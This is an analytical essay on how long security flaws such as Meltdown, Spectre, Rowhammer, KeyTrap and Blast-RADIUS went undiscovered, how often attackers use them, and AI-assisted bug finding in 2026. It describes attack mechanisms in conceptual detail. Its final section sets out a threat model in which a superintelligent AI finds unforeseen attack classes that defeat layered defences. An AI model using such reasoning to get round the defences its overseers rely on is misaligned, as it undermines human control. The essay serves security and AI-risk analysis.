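In the released copy of the document that revealed the 1943 discovery, the NSA left the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" visible but redacted most of the text beneath them. The headings show that the agency had studied more kinds of leak by 1972, but readers can't tell how well these worked or whether public researchers have since found them all.

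Unexplained defences sometimes give outsiders an earlier clue. The Soviet interference limits, the ban on electric typewriters, the S-boxes in DES and the extra shift in SHA-1 were all precautions against undisclosed attacks. Such clues are hard to interpret, and for years critics of DES thought the S-boxes might contain a trap door, when IBM had chosen these tables to make the cipher stronger.

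## How long flaws stay undiscovered

Official secrecy explains only part of the delay before an attack becomes public. Often a flaw exists for decades before anyone, inside or outside government, is known to have found it. Four dates help explain the delay: when designers introduced the flaw, when someone first recorded a hint of it, when someone first made an attack work, and when the attack became public. The latent period runs from the flaw's introduction to its first known discovery, usually the first working attack.

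| Attack | Introduced | First hint | First known working attack | Public | Latent period in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 1995 | 1995, a warning about early fetching | 2017 | 2018 | 22 |
| Spectre | 1995 | 2006, keys leaked by branch predictors | 2017 | 2018 | 22 |
| Rowhammer | 2010 | 2012, an Intel patent application | 2014 | 2014 | 2 |
| Kaminsky's DNS attack | 1983 | 1995, a warning about short ID numbers | 2008 | 2008 | 25 |
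| FragAttacks on Wi-Fi | 1997 | 2007, an unprotected flag | 2020 | 2021 | 23 |
| KeyTrap on DNSSEC | 1999 | 2005, a warning about costly signatures | 2023 | 2024 | 24 |
| Blast-RADIUS | 1997 | 2004, MD5 collisions | 2024 | 2024 | 27 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes Google's estimate that Meltdown potentially affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995, but Google had tested only models going back to 2011. The latent period for Rowhammer starts in 2010, the date of the oldest vulnerable module that Kim and colleagues found. It ends with Intel's patent application because Intel knew of the effect by then.

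### Four flaws in network protocols

The last four attacks in the table exploit flaws in the design of a protocol, so a program could follow the standard exactly and still be vulnerable.

Dan Kaminsky's attack targets resolvers, the servers that look up Internet addresses for users. A resolver accepts the first reply that carries the right 16-bit ID number. If the resolver always uses the same port, an attacker who sends 100 forged replies before the real one arrives has a 1 in 655 chance of success. After a failed attempt, the resolver stores the real answer, often for a day, and doesn't send another query until that answer expires. At one attempt a day, success would take almost two years on average.

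Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking for 1.example.com, 2.example.com and so on, none of which the resolver has stored. Each forged reply also gives a false address for the server in charge of example.com. At ten attempts a second, 655 attempts take about a minute. Paul Vixie, who maintained the main DNS software, had warned in 1995 that 16-bit IDs were too short, and Atkins and Austein's threat analysis discussed guessing them in 2004. Bernstein's DNS software already used random ports, which made guessing far harder.

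In 2021, Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a group of Wi-Fi flaws, the oldest of which dates from 1997. One involves a flag, added in a later version of the standard, that marks a frame as containing several small packets. The encryption doesn't protect this flag, so an attacker can change it and make the receiver misread one packet as several. People drafting the standard noticed this in 2007, but they couldn't see how anyone would exploit it, and products based on the draft were already on sale, so they made protection optional. In 2020, none of the devices Vanhoef tested supported that protection.

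In DNSSEC, each signature identifies its key by a short tag that several keys can share, and the standard requires resolvers to try every matching key. An answer with 500 such keys and 500 signatures could therefore require 250,000 checks. The KeyTrap attack used this rule and could stall one common resolver for up to 16 hours with a single answer. The 2005 DNSSEC standard warned that attackers might waste a resolver's time with complicated signatures, but apparently nobody had worked out how much time the rule about matching keys could waste.

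Network equipment uses RADIUS to check with a central server whether to admit a user, and RADIUS protects the server's reply with MD5. The Blast-RADIUS attack turns a refusal into an acceptance by using a chosen-prefix collision, the technique found in the Flame malware. Cryptographers had known about MD5 collisions for two decades, but this attack requires computing one before the equipment times out. The researchers who developed it cut the computation time from hours to minutes.

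### What the early warnings missed

In 1973, ten years before he explained the Tenex flaw, Lampson published a note on the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from passing on the data it processes. He pointed out that a program with no permission to communicate could still signal by varying how much it computes or how often it uses the disk, since another program on the machine could detect the change in speed. He thought that the operating system could hide such signals, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. But his threat model assumed a program that leaks on purpose, whereas the programs exploited in the attacks on AES and RSA leak unintentionally.

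Wei-Ming Hu, who worked on a high-security operating system at Digital Equipment Corporation, applied the same idea to processor caches in 1992. A program with secret data could leave the cache in a state that another program could detect by timing its own reads. Hu suggested running programs in order of secrecy, so the system has to clear the cache only when it moves from a more secret program to a less secret one. He too was worried about deliberate signalling. Researchers first extracted keys from ordinary encryption software through the cache about a decade later.

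A 1995 paper on Intel's 80x86 processors, by Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell, looks much closer to Meltdown. It warns that prefetching "may fetch otherwise inaccessible instructions" in a mode meant for older programs. Dave B's mailing-list post *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!* (2018) quotes this warning and traces it to a 1992 paper. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) concludes that the vulnerabilities were old and took twenty years to exploit.

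The 1995 paper's warning about early instruction fetching did not fully anticipate Meltdown. Fetching an instruction early doesn't reveal it. Meltdown also needs the processor to let later instructions use a forbidden value, and the attacker needs a way to recover that value from the cache. The paper's broader complaint has held up better: people examined hardware protection much less closely than software, and this was becoming harder to justify as chips grew more complicated.

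The earliest attacks on branch predictors were also much more limited than Spectre. In 2006, Onur Acıiçmez and colleagues recovered keys by observing which branches a program actually took. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) has some justification for claiming a new class of attack, because its attacker makes the victim run instructions that it should never have run.

Memory manufacturers had the most direct knowledge of disturbance between cells, which they had dealt with since the first commercial DRAM chips in the early 1970s. Intel's 2012 patent application described a command for refreshing the rows next to a hammered row. They were trying to prevent accidental errors, and did not consider that someone might open the rows on purpose.

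Across the seven attacks, the median gap between the first hint and a working attack is 13 years. I can identify these hints only because the attacks later worked, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that came to nothing, so the gap doesn't mean that a careful reader could have predicted the attacks.

### Lifetimes of ordinary vulnerabilities

Ordinary coding errors are numerous enough that researchers can measure statistically how long they go undiscovered. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities through seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Of the vulnerabilities, 62% were already present in the first version they examined. Half of those went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years after that version was released.

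Later studies cover more software but are less careful about when each flaw was introduced. Security notices often list every version up to a certain number as affected, even if nobody has checked the oldest ones. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) used the affected versions listed for flaws in three cryptographic libraries and found a median lifetime of 4.18 years. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one and found averages of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the collection of packages. In its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub gives 218 weeks before disclosure but warns that its method probably overstates the time.

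Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by using the code itself to date flaws. For more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, they checked when developers had last changed the lines involved in each repair. This can give the wrong date for a single flaw, but the errors largely cancel out in a big sample. The average lifetime was about four years, ranging from two in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven in OpenSSL.

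When Linux developers fix a bug, they often note which change introduced it. In January 2026, Jenny Guanni Qu used these notes to date about 125,000 kernel bugs, and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average before being fixed, and more than 20 years at most. Most were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, so this average isn't directly comparable with the others.

All of these samples leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, which tend to be the long-lived ones. Suppose a ten-year-old program has contained the same flaws since its release, and each flaw takes 20 years to find on average, with a constant chance of discovery. By now people will have found 39% of them, at an average age of 4.6 years. If the flaws took 100 years to find on average, people would have found only 10%, at an average age of 4.9 years. The observed lifetimes are almost the same in both cases, although the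 flaws take five times as long to find in the second.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A private collection of flaws avoids part of this problem because it includes flaws the public hasn't found. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group they call BUSBY. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and these were all zero-days, meaning no public fix existed when BUSBY found them. By March 2016, 40% had become public, 38% were still secret, and the rest had an uncertain status or had disappeared when developers rewrote the code.

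Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a range of 5.4 to 8.8. They counted from BUSBY's discovery, so the flaws themselves were older. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. At that rate, the share they would find over an average lifetime is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^6.9 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third.

The two published figures, 6.9 years and 5.7%, don't fit together well. The model behind the 6.9 years assumes a constant risk, under which about 13% of exploits would become public in the first year and 63% within 6.9 years. The difference may be partly because the 5.7% is a median over years that varied widely. The one-third estimate is therefore better treated as low.

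*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined public reports of over 2,600 vulnerabilities and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. A rediscovery meant that two different parties had reported the same flaw, usually before a fix became public. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only two of OpenSSL's 57 flaws had a second finder. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted some repeat reports that didn't come from two different parties. Google's testing software had automatically generated many of these for Chrome.

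These percentages cover a reporting period that often lasted weeks rather than a year, so the contrast with the 5.7% is larger than it looks. The two studies also cover different people. Many of those who report browser flaws use similar automated tools, and in some of the Chrome pairs one finder was Google's own tester. A group that sells exploits has good reason to look for flaws that such tools miss, so both rates could be right for the people they cover.

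Neither study measures how often adversaries find the same flaw and also keep it secret, which is what matters most to a government deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about the ones adversaries keep to themselves. Exploit sellers also disagree about how long flaws stay undiscovered. One seller, Brown, told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum three.

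### Meltdown and Spectre, found several times in a year

Meltdown and Spectre went undiscovered for about 22 years, as far as is known, and then several teams found them within months of each other. If discoveries came at random, about once every 22 years, the chance of a second within eight months of the first would be 3%. Either the flaws had become much easier to find by 2017, or the teams influenced one another.

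Anders Fogh, a German security researcher who nearly found Meltdown himself, argues for the first explanation in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). He compares research on processors to mapping unknown territory, where everyone starts from the same published map and so reaches the same frontier. Cache attacks dated from about 2005, and Flush+Reload from 2014. In 2013, researchers showed that a processor did much of the work of a forbidden read before blocking it, which revealed the kernel's location in memory but not its contents. By the end of 2016, others had shown that branch prediction also leaked information. Fogh describes Meltdown as a blind spot surrounded by these known results.

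He and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology had also repeatedly come up with the same ideas on earlier projects, including one that detected cache use by timing the instruction that clears the cache. These overlaps support his explanation, although the two men knew each other and sometimes exchanged hints.

The route was less clear at the time than in hindsight. Fogh suggested the idea to Gruss and Michael Schwarz in March 2017, but all three were very sceptical and put it aside. In July, Fogh published a failed attempt to read kernel memory, but Jann Horn of Google had already succeeded. According to the Taipei Times (2018), Horn discovered the flaw in April and told the chip makers on 1 June. Fogh confirms that Horn reported it before the July post and hadn't seen Fogh's work.

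The Graz team's discovery was less independent. Schwarz told the newspaper that they had wondered why companies were working so hard to get a particular defence into Linux, and concluded that the companies must be hiding a serious attack. Knowing that there was something to find gave the team a large advantage. Shared knowledge explains Horn's and Fogh's work well, while the secret repair effort helps explain why the Graz team followed so soon.

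### Old flaws found with AI systems

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

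When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the gaps in what the other computer has acknowledged receiving. Code from 1998 checked where each newly acknowledged range ended but not where it began. Positions in the data wrap round like the hours on a clock, so the program decides which of two positions comes first by taking the shorter way round. If a gap begins at 12 o'clock and the last acknowledged byte is at 1, a range that begins at half past six counts as both earlier than 12 and later than 1. That should be impossible, and it made the program delete its only gap record and then try to add to the deleted record.

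The flaw existed for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their figures could not include it because nobody had found it yet. Anthropic found it in a search of OpenBSD that took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The same search produced several dozen other findings.

A second flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each picture and uses 65,535 to mean "no section". An attacker can create a picture with so many sections that a real one gets that number, which makes the program write outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganized the code, so a single flaw can have two dates of introduction. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit for anything more than a crash.

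In January 2026, the OpenSSL project fixed 12 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. AISLE dated three of them to 1998–2000. Like the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, they were coding errors, which a programmer can repair without changing a standard or a chip.

Anthropic's examples are a poor guide to whether its model can also find design flaws. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because existing tools can confirm them automatically, and no such tool would detect a flaw like KeyTrap. They could describe very few of their results because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders can't yet check the ages or causes of the rest. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

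## How often real attackers have used these attack classes

Researchers discovered and published most of the attacks described so far. Their use outside laboratories varies widely. Criminals and hobbyists have used fault injection for decades, but nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack that used Rowhammer.

### Pirates and console owners

The heaviest known users of these attacks have been people attacking devices they own. In the 1990s, pay-television companies sent each subscriber a smartcard that held the decryption keys, and pirates glitched the card's clock or supply voltage to take control of it. In response, the American satellite company DirecTV broadcast commands that trapped pirated cards in an endless loop, most famously a week before the Super Bowl in January 2001. Pirates sold devices called unloopers, which glitched a disabled card's processor out of the loop. DirecTV then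 sued thousands of people who had bought such equipment.

Attackers broke the security of Microsoft's Xbox 360 console with a timing attack and later with a fault attack. At start-up, the console compared a 16-byte code one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, as the PIN lock does. In 2007, hobbyists timed this check to find a valid code in about 2,000 attempts on average, instead of 2^127. They could then reinstall an older version of the system software with a known flaw.

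Microsoft closed that route, but in 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, published a way to slow the processor down and send it a very short reset pulse during another start-up check, so that it accepted altered software. This worked about one time in four, so an added chip repeated the attempt until it succeeded. GliGli explained that software attacks on the console mostly didn't work, because Microsoft had designed it to resist them. Chips that glitch the Nintendo Switch were later sold commercially, and in 2022 Gary Bowser, a member of the group Team Xecuter, received a 40-month prison sentence for his part in selling console-hacking devices.

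### Car keys and websites

Car theft is weak evidence that real attackers use these attack classes. In 2008, Thomas Eisenbarth and colleagues used power analysis to extract the manufacturer's key behind KeeLoq, a cipher in many car and garage remotes, which let them clone a remote after intercepting two of its transmissions. Nobody has publicly tied a theft to this method. Thieves who clone keys usually plug a programming tool into the car's diagnostic socket, and others relay the radio signal between the car and a key inside the owner's house. The relay exploits the designers' assumption that a key that responds must be nearby, but the thief doesn't extract a secret.

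Attackers have used padding oracle attacks against real websites. In September 2010, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated such an attack against ASP.NET, Microsoft's software for building websites. Microsoft reported limited attacks within days and issued an emergency fix 11 days after its first warning.

### A Spectre exploit in a commercial toolkit

Shortly after researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, security companies saw a burst of related files on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. According to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*, the files were harmless variations on the researchers' demonstrations.

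Julien Voisin's *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021) describes a Linux exploit, uploaded in February 2021, that reads a file of the user's choice from kernel memory, by default the one that holds the password hashes. On an unpatched Fedora machine this took a couple of minutes. No antivirus program flagged the exploit before Voisin wrote about it. But it relied on memory locations that its programmers had listed for only a few versions of Linux, and it stopped running if the processor had SMAP, a feature that restricts the kernel's access to ordinary programs' memory.

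Vumetric's *Working Windows and Linux Spectre exploits found on VirusTotal* (2021) traces the exploits to an installer for Canvas, a toolkit that Immunity sold to penetration testers. TechBeacon's *Spectre returns to haunt us* found no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack. However, Binary Defense pointed out that criminals could probably get the leaked tool as easily as researchers could.

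There is even less evidence that real attackers have used Rowhammer. TechRadar reported no known use in the wild when it covered the graphics-card attacks of spring 2026, and GPUThor, published in September, is another laboratory demonstration.

| Attack class | Use outside laboratories | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | smartcards and consoles, since the 1990s | very good: court cases and products on sale |
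| Timing analysis | Xbox 360, 2007 | good: hobbyists published working tools |
| Padding oracles | ASP.NET websites, 2010 | good that it happened, poor on the scale |
| Power analysis | no confirmed theft of a car | poor: a thief would leave little trace of it |
| Emanations | espionage, from the 1950s at the latest | mixed: official histories and one memoir |
| Tampering with builds | SolarWinds, XZ Utils and others | very good, but no self-reproducing compiler |
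| Meltdown and Spectre | a commercial exploit, no confirmed victim | good for the exploit, poor on its use |
| Rowhammer | none confirmed | poor: few victims would know to look |

### How intrusions usually begin

Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes an annual report on how attackers get in, the *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches. According to Security Point Break (2026), attackers began by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials such as stolen passwords in 13%. Credentials had ranked first throughout the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They fell partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to deceive someone.

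The other report, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for its clients. It draws on over 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025 and found that 32% of intrusions began with an exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts voice phishing second, at 11%. According to SecurityWeek, 10% began with an earlier compromise, 9% with stolen credentials and 6% with email phishing.

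Most of these attacks need no new attack class. The 31% and 32% include some flaws that defenders didn't know about, but many victims hadn't installed a fix. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploits.

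How common Rowhammer or Spectre attacks are can't be determined from these figures. An attacker usually needs access to the machine before using either, so a breach that began with a stolen password and continued with Rowhammer would be counted under stolen passwords. Mandiant's percentages also cover only cases where investigators could identify how the attacker got in.

### The practitioner's objection

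In 2022, a commenter with the username "anonymousaisafety", who described a career in hardware and software systems, argued on the forum LessWrong that Rowhammer and similar attacks matter far less than the research suggests. Eight years after Rowhammer's discovery, dozens of researchers had reproduced it, but no known attacker had used it. The commenter attributed the lack of real attacks to Rowhammer's demanding requirements. The attacker must know the exact hardware and software, run code on the machine, have minutes to days without interruption, and avoid crashing the machine while flipping bits semi-randomly.

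A designer can therefore deny the attacker these conditions. The commenter's secure machine keeps its program in read-only memory and runs no outside code. It accepts only authenticated messages in a fixed format, at a limited rate. For critical work, three such computers compare their results and vote. The commenter conceded that a machine that runs strangers' code will eventually be compromised.

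In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could attack machines it knew nothing about. They handed out thousands of USB sticks with software that examined a computer, worked out how its memory was arranged, and tried up to seven hammering tools. Participants returned 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers, 93 of which (11.3%) had bit flips. At that rate, an attack on one particular machine would usually fail, but an attacker who needed any one machine in an office of 30 would succeed 97% of the time if the computers' vulnerabilities were independent, though offices tend to buy many of the same model.

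That 11.3% could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the sticks started their own operating system, with memory settings an intruder normally wouldn't have, and the tests checked only for bit flips without trying to exploit them. It may be too low because the tools failed to work out the memory layout in 55% of the tests, and the researchers had left out the best tool for AMD processors. None of the 83 tests on DDR5 machines produced a flip, although Phoenix has since flipped bits in DDR5. *ρHammer* (2025) reports 995 and 2,291 flips a minute on two newer generations of Intel processor where an earlier tool produced none. Longer tests also found a larger share of machines vulnerable, up to 31% of those tested for 60 hours, but these were largely computers from one institution's teaching rooms.

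The attacker does need to **run code on the target**, but cloud companies sell that access. Researchers who developed a 2025 attack on public clouds told CyberScoop that these companies' business is "remote code execution as a service". *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2026) combined two flaws that cloud companies thought they had dealt with. The first, L1TF, is related to Foreshadow and lets a virtual machine read data from a processor core's fastest cache. Cloud companies had tried to keep other customers' secrets out of that cache. The second flaw, half of a Spectre gadget, makes the host fetch a secret into the cache, where L1TF can read it.

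VUSec identified the other customers on the same machine in Google's cloud, listed the programs they were running, and took a web server's cryptographic key. The team worked on machines reserved for the test, so no outside customer was at risk. Amazon's additional defences limited the same attack to data that wasn't sensitive. Google paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. The researchers needed no detailed knowledge of the host or the victim, which also weakens the condition about known software.

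*Rain* needed 15 hours on average to steal the key on a busy machine, and a cloud customer can pay for 15 uninterrupted hours. Attacks through graphics cards have become much faster. With the original GPUHammer technique, Lin and colleagues needed nearly 22 hours to take over a computer through an RTX A6000, almost all of it spent searching for a useful bit flip. GPUThor needed 1.1 minutes. With error correction switched on, GPUThor needed four days of preparation and then less than two minutes for the attack.

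On a graphics card with error correction, carelessly flipping bits would cause repeated shutdowns. Lin and colleagues avoided this by locating the two weak bits one at a time, which is why the preparation took days. The attack itself still crashes the card, but the attacker's program gains administrator rights on the main computer in less than one millisecond, well before the shutdown, and keeps them after the crash. This version of the attack requires the IOMMU to be off and the attacker to have sole use of the card. The researchers got no flips on the newer cards they tried, or on those with high-bandwidth memory.

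None of this defeats the commenter's simple, redundant machine. If an attacker had a one in a thousand chance of causing a particular useful bit flip in one computer, the chance of causing it in at least two of three independent computers would be about three in a million. But voting protects only against corruption, not eavesdropping, because an eavesdropper could get the key from any of the three computers that hold it. Timing, power and acoustic attacks don't need code on the target either. Authenticating messages would keep strangers from sending the roughly one million queries that Brumley and Boneh used, provided the check on each message doesn't itself leak information.

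The objection is therefore right about a flight computer and increasingly wrong about a rented server.

### Why confirmed cases are rare

The simplest explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Someone who can get a password by phoning a help desk has no reason to spend four days profiling a memory chip. The breach reports support this, and so does the behavior of Xbox owners, who turned to glitching when software attacks stopped working.

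The fragility of these attacks must also have discouraged attackers. The Canvas exploit worked on a short list of systems, and an automated attack that fails on eight out of nine machines isn't attractive to a criminal with alternatives. Fragility is a weaker explanation now than it was in 2022. Heckel and colleagues think an attack that works on a tenth of machines is enough to interest attackers, and the cloud and graphics-card results come from equipment that companies rent out.

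Attackers may also be using these methods without anyone noticing. Spectre only reads data, and ordinary system logs don't record what is in a cache. Rowhammer is easier to catch where memory has error correction, because the hardware counts the errors it corrects. Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden jumps in that count, but they also found that the counter on Nvidia's cards largely stops after a few thousand errors. The replacement of a damaged row would be another warning sign, but they found that a triple flip doesn't trigger it.

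Ordinary criminals probably seldom use these attacks because easier methods work. How often intelligence agencies use them is unknown, since they have the skill to make fragile attacks work and good reason to hide them.

Cloud companies could provide better evidence by publishing unexplained bursts of memory errors across their servers. If one company monitored 10,000 randomly chosen servers for a year and found no attack, the true rate would very likely be below 3 in 10,000 a year, at least for attacks that the error counters can register. Stolen toolkits would also help, because they show what attackers have regardless of what victims record. The tools that leaked from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015, and from the NSA over the following two years, mostly exploited ordinary software flaws. Researchers could also repeat the FLIPPYRAM survey as the tools improve, to test whether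 criminals avoid these attacks because they are fragile or because other attacks are cheaper. If automated attacks came to work on half of all machines and criminals still ignored them, fragility was probably not the main obstacle.

If defenders closed the easier routes, by patching within days and replacing passwords with logins that can't be phished, some attackers would give up. Others would bribe employees or buy software flaws unknown to the vendor before they tried anything as awkward as Rowhammer. Companies that share hardware with strangers would have the most reason to worry, because an attacker can rent space on the same machine as the victim and doesn't have to break in first.

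## What the record implies about a far more inventive adversary

Criminals rarely bother with Rowhammer or Spectre because stealing a password is easier. An adversary that found difficult attacks easy would have no such reason to avoid them. People who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, therefore draw an argument from the history of these attacks:

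1. Expert designers have repeatedly missed whole attack classes.
2. More such classes probably remain.
3. A more capable adversary would find them sooner than people do.
4. Defences that experts judge secure against humans may therefore fail against that adversary.

The conclusion follows, but it is weak, because almost any defence may fail. It is useful only with some idea of which systems would fail, how soon, and what a defender could do about it.

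### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

The history of side channels is a list of systems that failed. Researchers seldom publish papers about systems that withstood such attacks, and journalists have no story to write about them. The list therefore can't show what share of carefully designed systems fall to an unforeseen attack.

This bias can't explain the record for ordinary computers, though, because the attacks weren't limited to a few products picked out afterwards. Meltdown affected nearly every Intel processor in use in 2018, and most of the memory modules that Kim and colleagues tested were vulnerable to Rowhammer.

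The mathematics of cryptography has held up better than the systems built on it. Mathematical attacks broke MD5, SHA-0 and SIKE, but nobody has publicly broken full AES, or RSA with properly chosen keys of today's sizes. Most of the surprises came from physical machines or from the interfaces between parts of a system. There is therefore strong evidence that experts miss whole classes of attack on machines that run untrusted programs or that an attacker can physically handle, but little evidence that they do so for a simple machine in a locked room.

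Gwern offers an explanation for these misses in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, which describes how hackers think as extreme reductionism. The hacker ignores what the parts are supposed to do and treats the system as material for building a different one. A designer can't think that way all the time. Somebody writing an operating system has to think of memory as numbered boxes that keep their contents, even though it is physically a grid of leaky capacitors. More skill at using that abstraction wouldn't have revealed Rowhammer.

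### Whether new classes will run out

Between 1995 and 2022, researchers published at least seven classes that worked against systems experts had thought sound: timing, faults, power analysis, cache attacks, Rowhammer, transient execution and Hertzbleed. That is about one every four years. (The count depends on how finely one divides them. Hertzbleed could also go under timing.)

The supply of new attack classes may shrink, because a computer can leak information only through effects that leave it or that it shares with something else, and researchers have already exploited time, power, radio waves, sound and light. Hertzbleed was new mainly because it turned a known power leak into a timing leak. But known effects can be combined in many more ways than there are effects, so researchers could keep finding new attacks after they run out of new effects.

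Designers also keep introducing new weaknesses. The oldest module in which Kim and colleagues found Rowhammer errors dates from 2010, and software could not be used to undervolt a processor until manufacturers let it control the voltage. If computers stopped changing, people might gradually find all their flaws, but the industry replaces its designs every few years.

In the Intel podcast episode *Why We Will Never Get Rid of Side Channels*, Daniel Gruss and Anders Fogh connect side channels to resource sharing. Sharing makes computers cheap, and when two programs share a component, one can usually affect how quickly the other runs.

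Several teams independently found Meltdown within months of each other, and two groups independently found the undervolting attack on SGX. Because these researchers had read the same papers, the overlap suggests only that few attack classes were within reach of what people knew at the time. It would be stronger evidence that few classes exist at all if the researchers had started from different knowledge.

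### From 22 years to 80 days

Meltdown and Spectre went undiscovered for about 22 years. If discovery time shrank in proportion to effort, an adversary that put in a hundred times as much would need

22 × 365 / 100 ≈ 80 days.

Some of the work can't be divided, though, because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If these steps take up a share *s* of the original time, then with *k* times the effort discovery takes

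*T* = 22 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) years.

With *s* at 1%, a hundredfold effort takes 160 days instead of 80. With *s* at 10%, it takes 2.4 years, and no amount of effort brings that below 2.2 years. Physical experiments can be slow, and thinking faster doesn't make a capacitor leak faster. The longest tests in the FLIPPYRAM survey ran for 60 hours, and GPUThor needed four days to find usable weak cells on a card with error correction.

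The adversary may also lack the hardware. It could simulate a chip, but a simulator built from the published specification leaves out the effects these attacks exploit. Simulated memory that follows the DRAM standard never flips a bit, however often a program accesses the same rows. This obstacle is smaller for an AI system than for most attackers, because such a system already runs on the kind of machine it would attack. How much it could measure would depend on which programs its operators let it run.

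On the other hand, 80 days could be too long. Hardly anyone was looking for most of those 22 years, so the delay reflects neglect as much as difficulty. Flush+Reload, one of the main tools, appeared only in 2014, and several small teams had found Meltdown by the end of 2017. If the discovery really took five years of work by one person, a hundredfold effort would take about 18 days.

The plausible range therefore runs from weeks to years, even for an adversary that resembles a larger group of human researchers. An adversary with better ideas might be much faster, or might find attack classes that people would never find. The human record gives no way to quantify either possibility.

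### What AI systems had found by late 2026

By late November 2026, no public report appears to have credited an AI system with a new attack class, though AI systems had found many new instances of old ones. One of the most serious was PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind as many as 70% of websites. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, Ryan Austin of the security company Calif found the flaws in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They lie in how PHP handles memory, a familiar source of vulnerabilities. Researchers had thought these weaknesses extremely hard to exploit, but with the model's help Austin could take over some servers in seconds.

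Attackers have used AI in similar ways. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) covers the first known case of an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that had no fix. As far as public accounts show, the intrusions AI agents carried out in 2026 relied on known attack classes.

The Reuters report *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*, published by Republic World, cites research by the security company VulnCheck that AI helped double the number of flaws discovered in a year. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that the flaws AI models find tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. PHP2Shell is a counterexample, but one case doesn't refute his claim about what is typical.

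The absence of a new class is weak evidence so far. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, dates the point at which AI-assisted bug finding became practical to the end of 2025, so these systems have had about a year. If they found classes at the human rate of one every four years, the chance of finding none in a year would be

e^(−1/4) ≈ 78%.

At ten times the human rate, the chance of a year without a discovery would be only 8%. Such a year is some evidence against a tenfold advantage, but only if people used the AI systems to look for new classes and published what they found. Anthropic's researchers, for example, concentrated on memory errors rather than new classes.

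Cryptanalysis may be a better test, because much of it needs no laboratory. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis. In the best case, cryptographers would gain real confidence in the hard problems their schemes rely on. Green allows that AI might instead undermine all of those problems, which would be a far larger failure than any side channel.

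### Three layers and one attack that defeats them all

Defenders who expect some of their measures to fail usually add more. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the adversary has a single attack that defeats all three. The chance of failure is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times as high. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only bring it down to 5.01%. Halving the chance of the shared attack would bring it down to 2.6%.

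Rowhammer is an attack of this sort. A browser's sandbox, the operating system and the isolation between virtual machines all rely on memory keeping its contents. Before 2014, an engineer could have checked each of these defences carefully and still mistakenly multiplied their failure rates as if they were independent.

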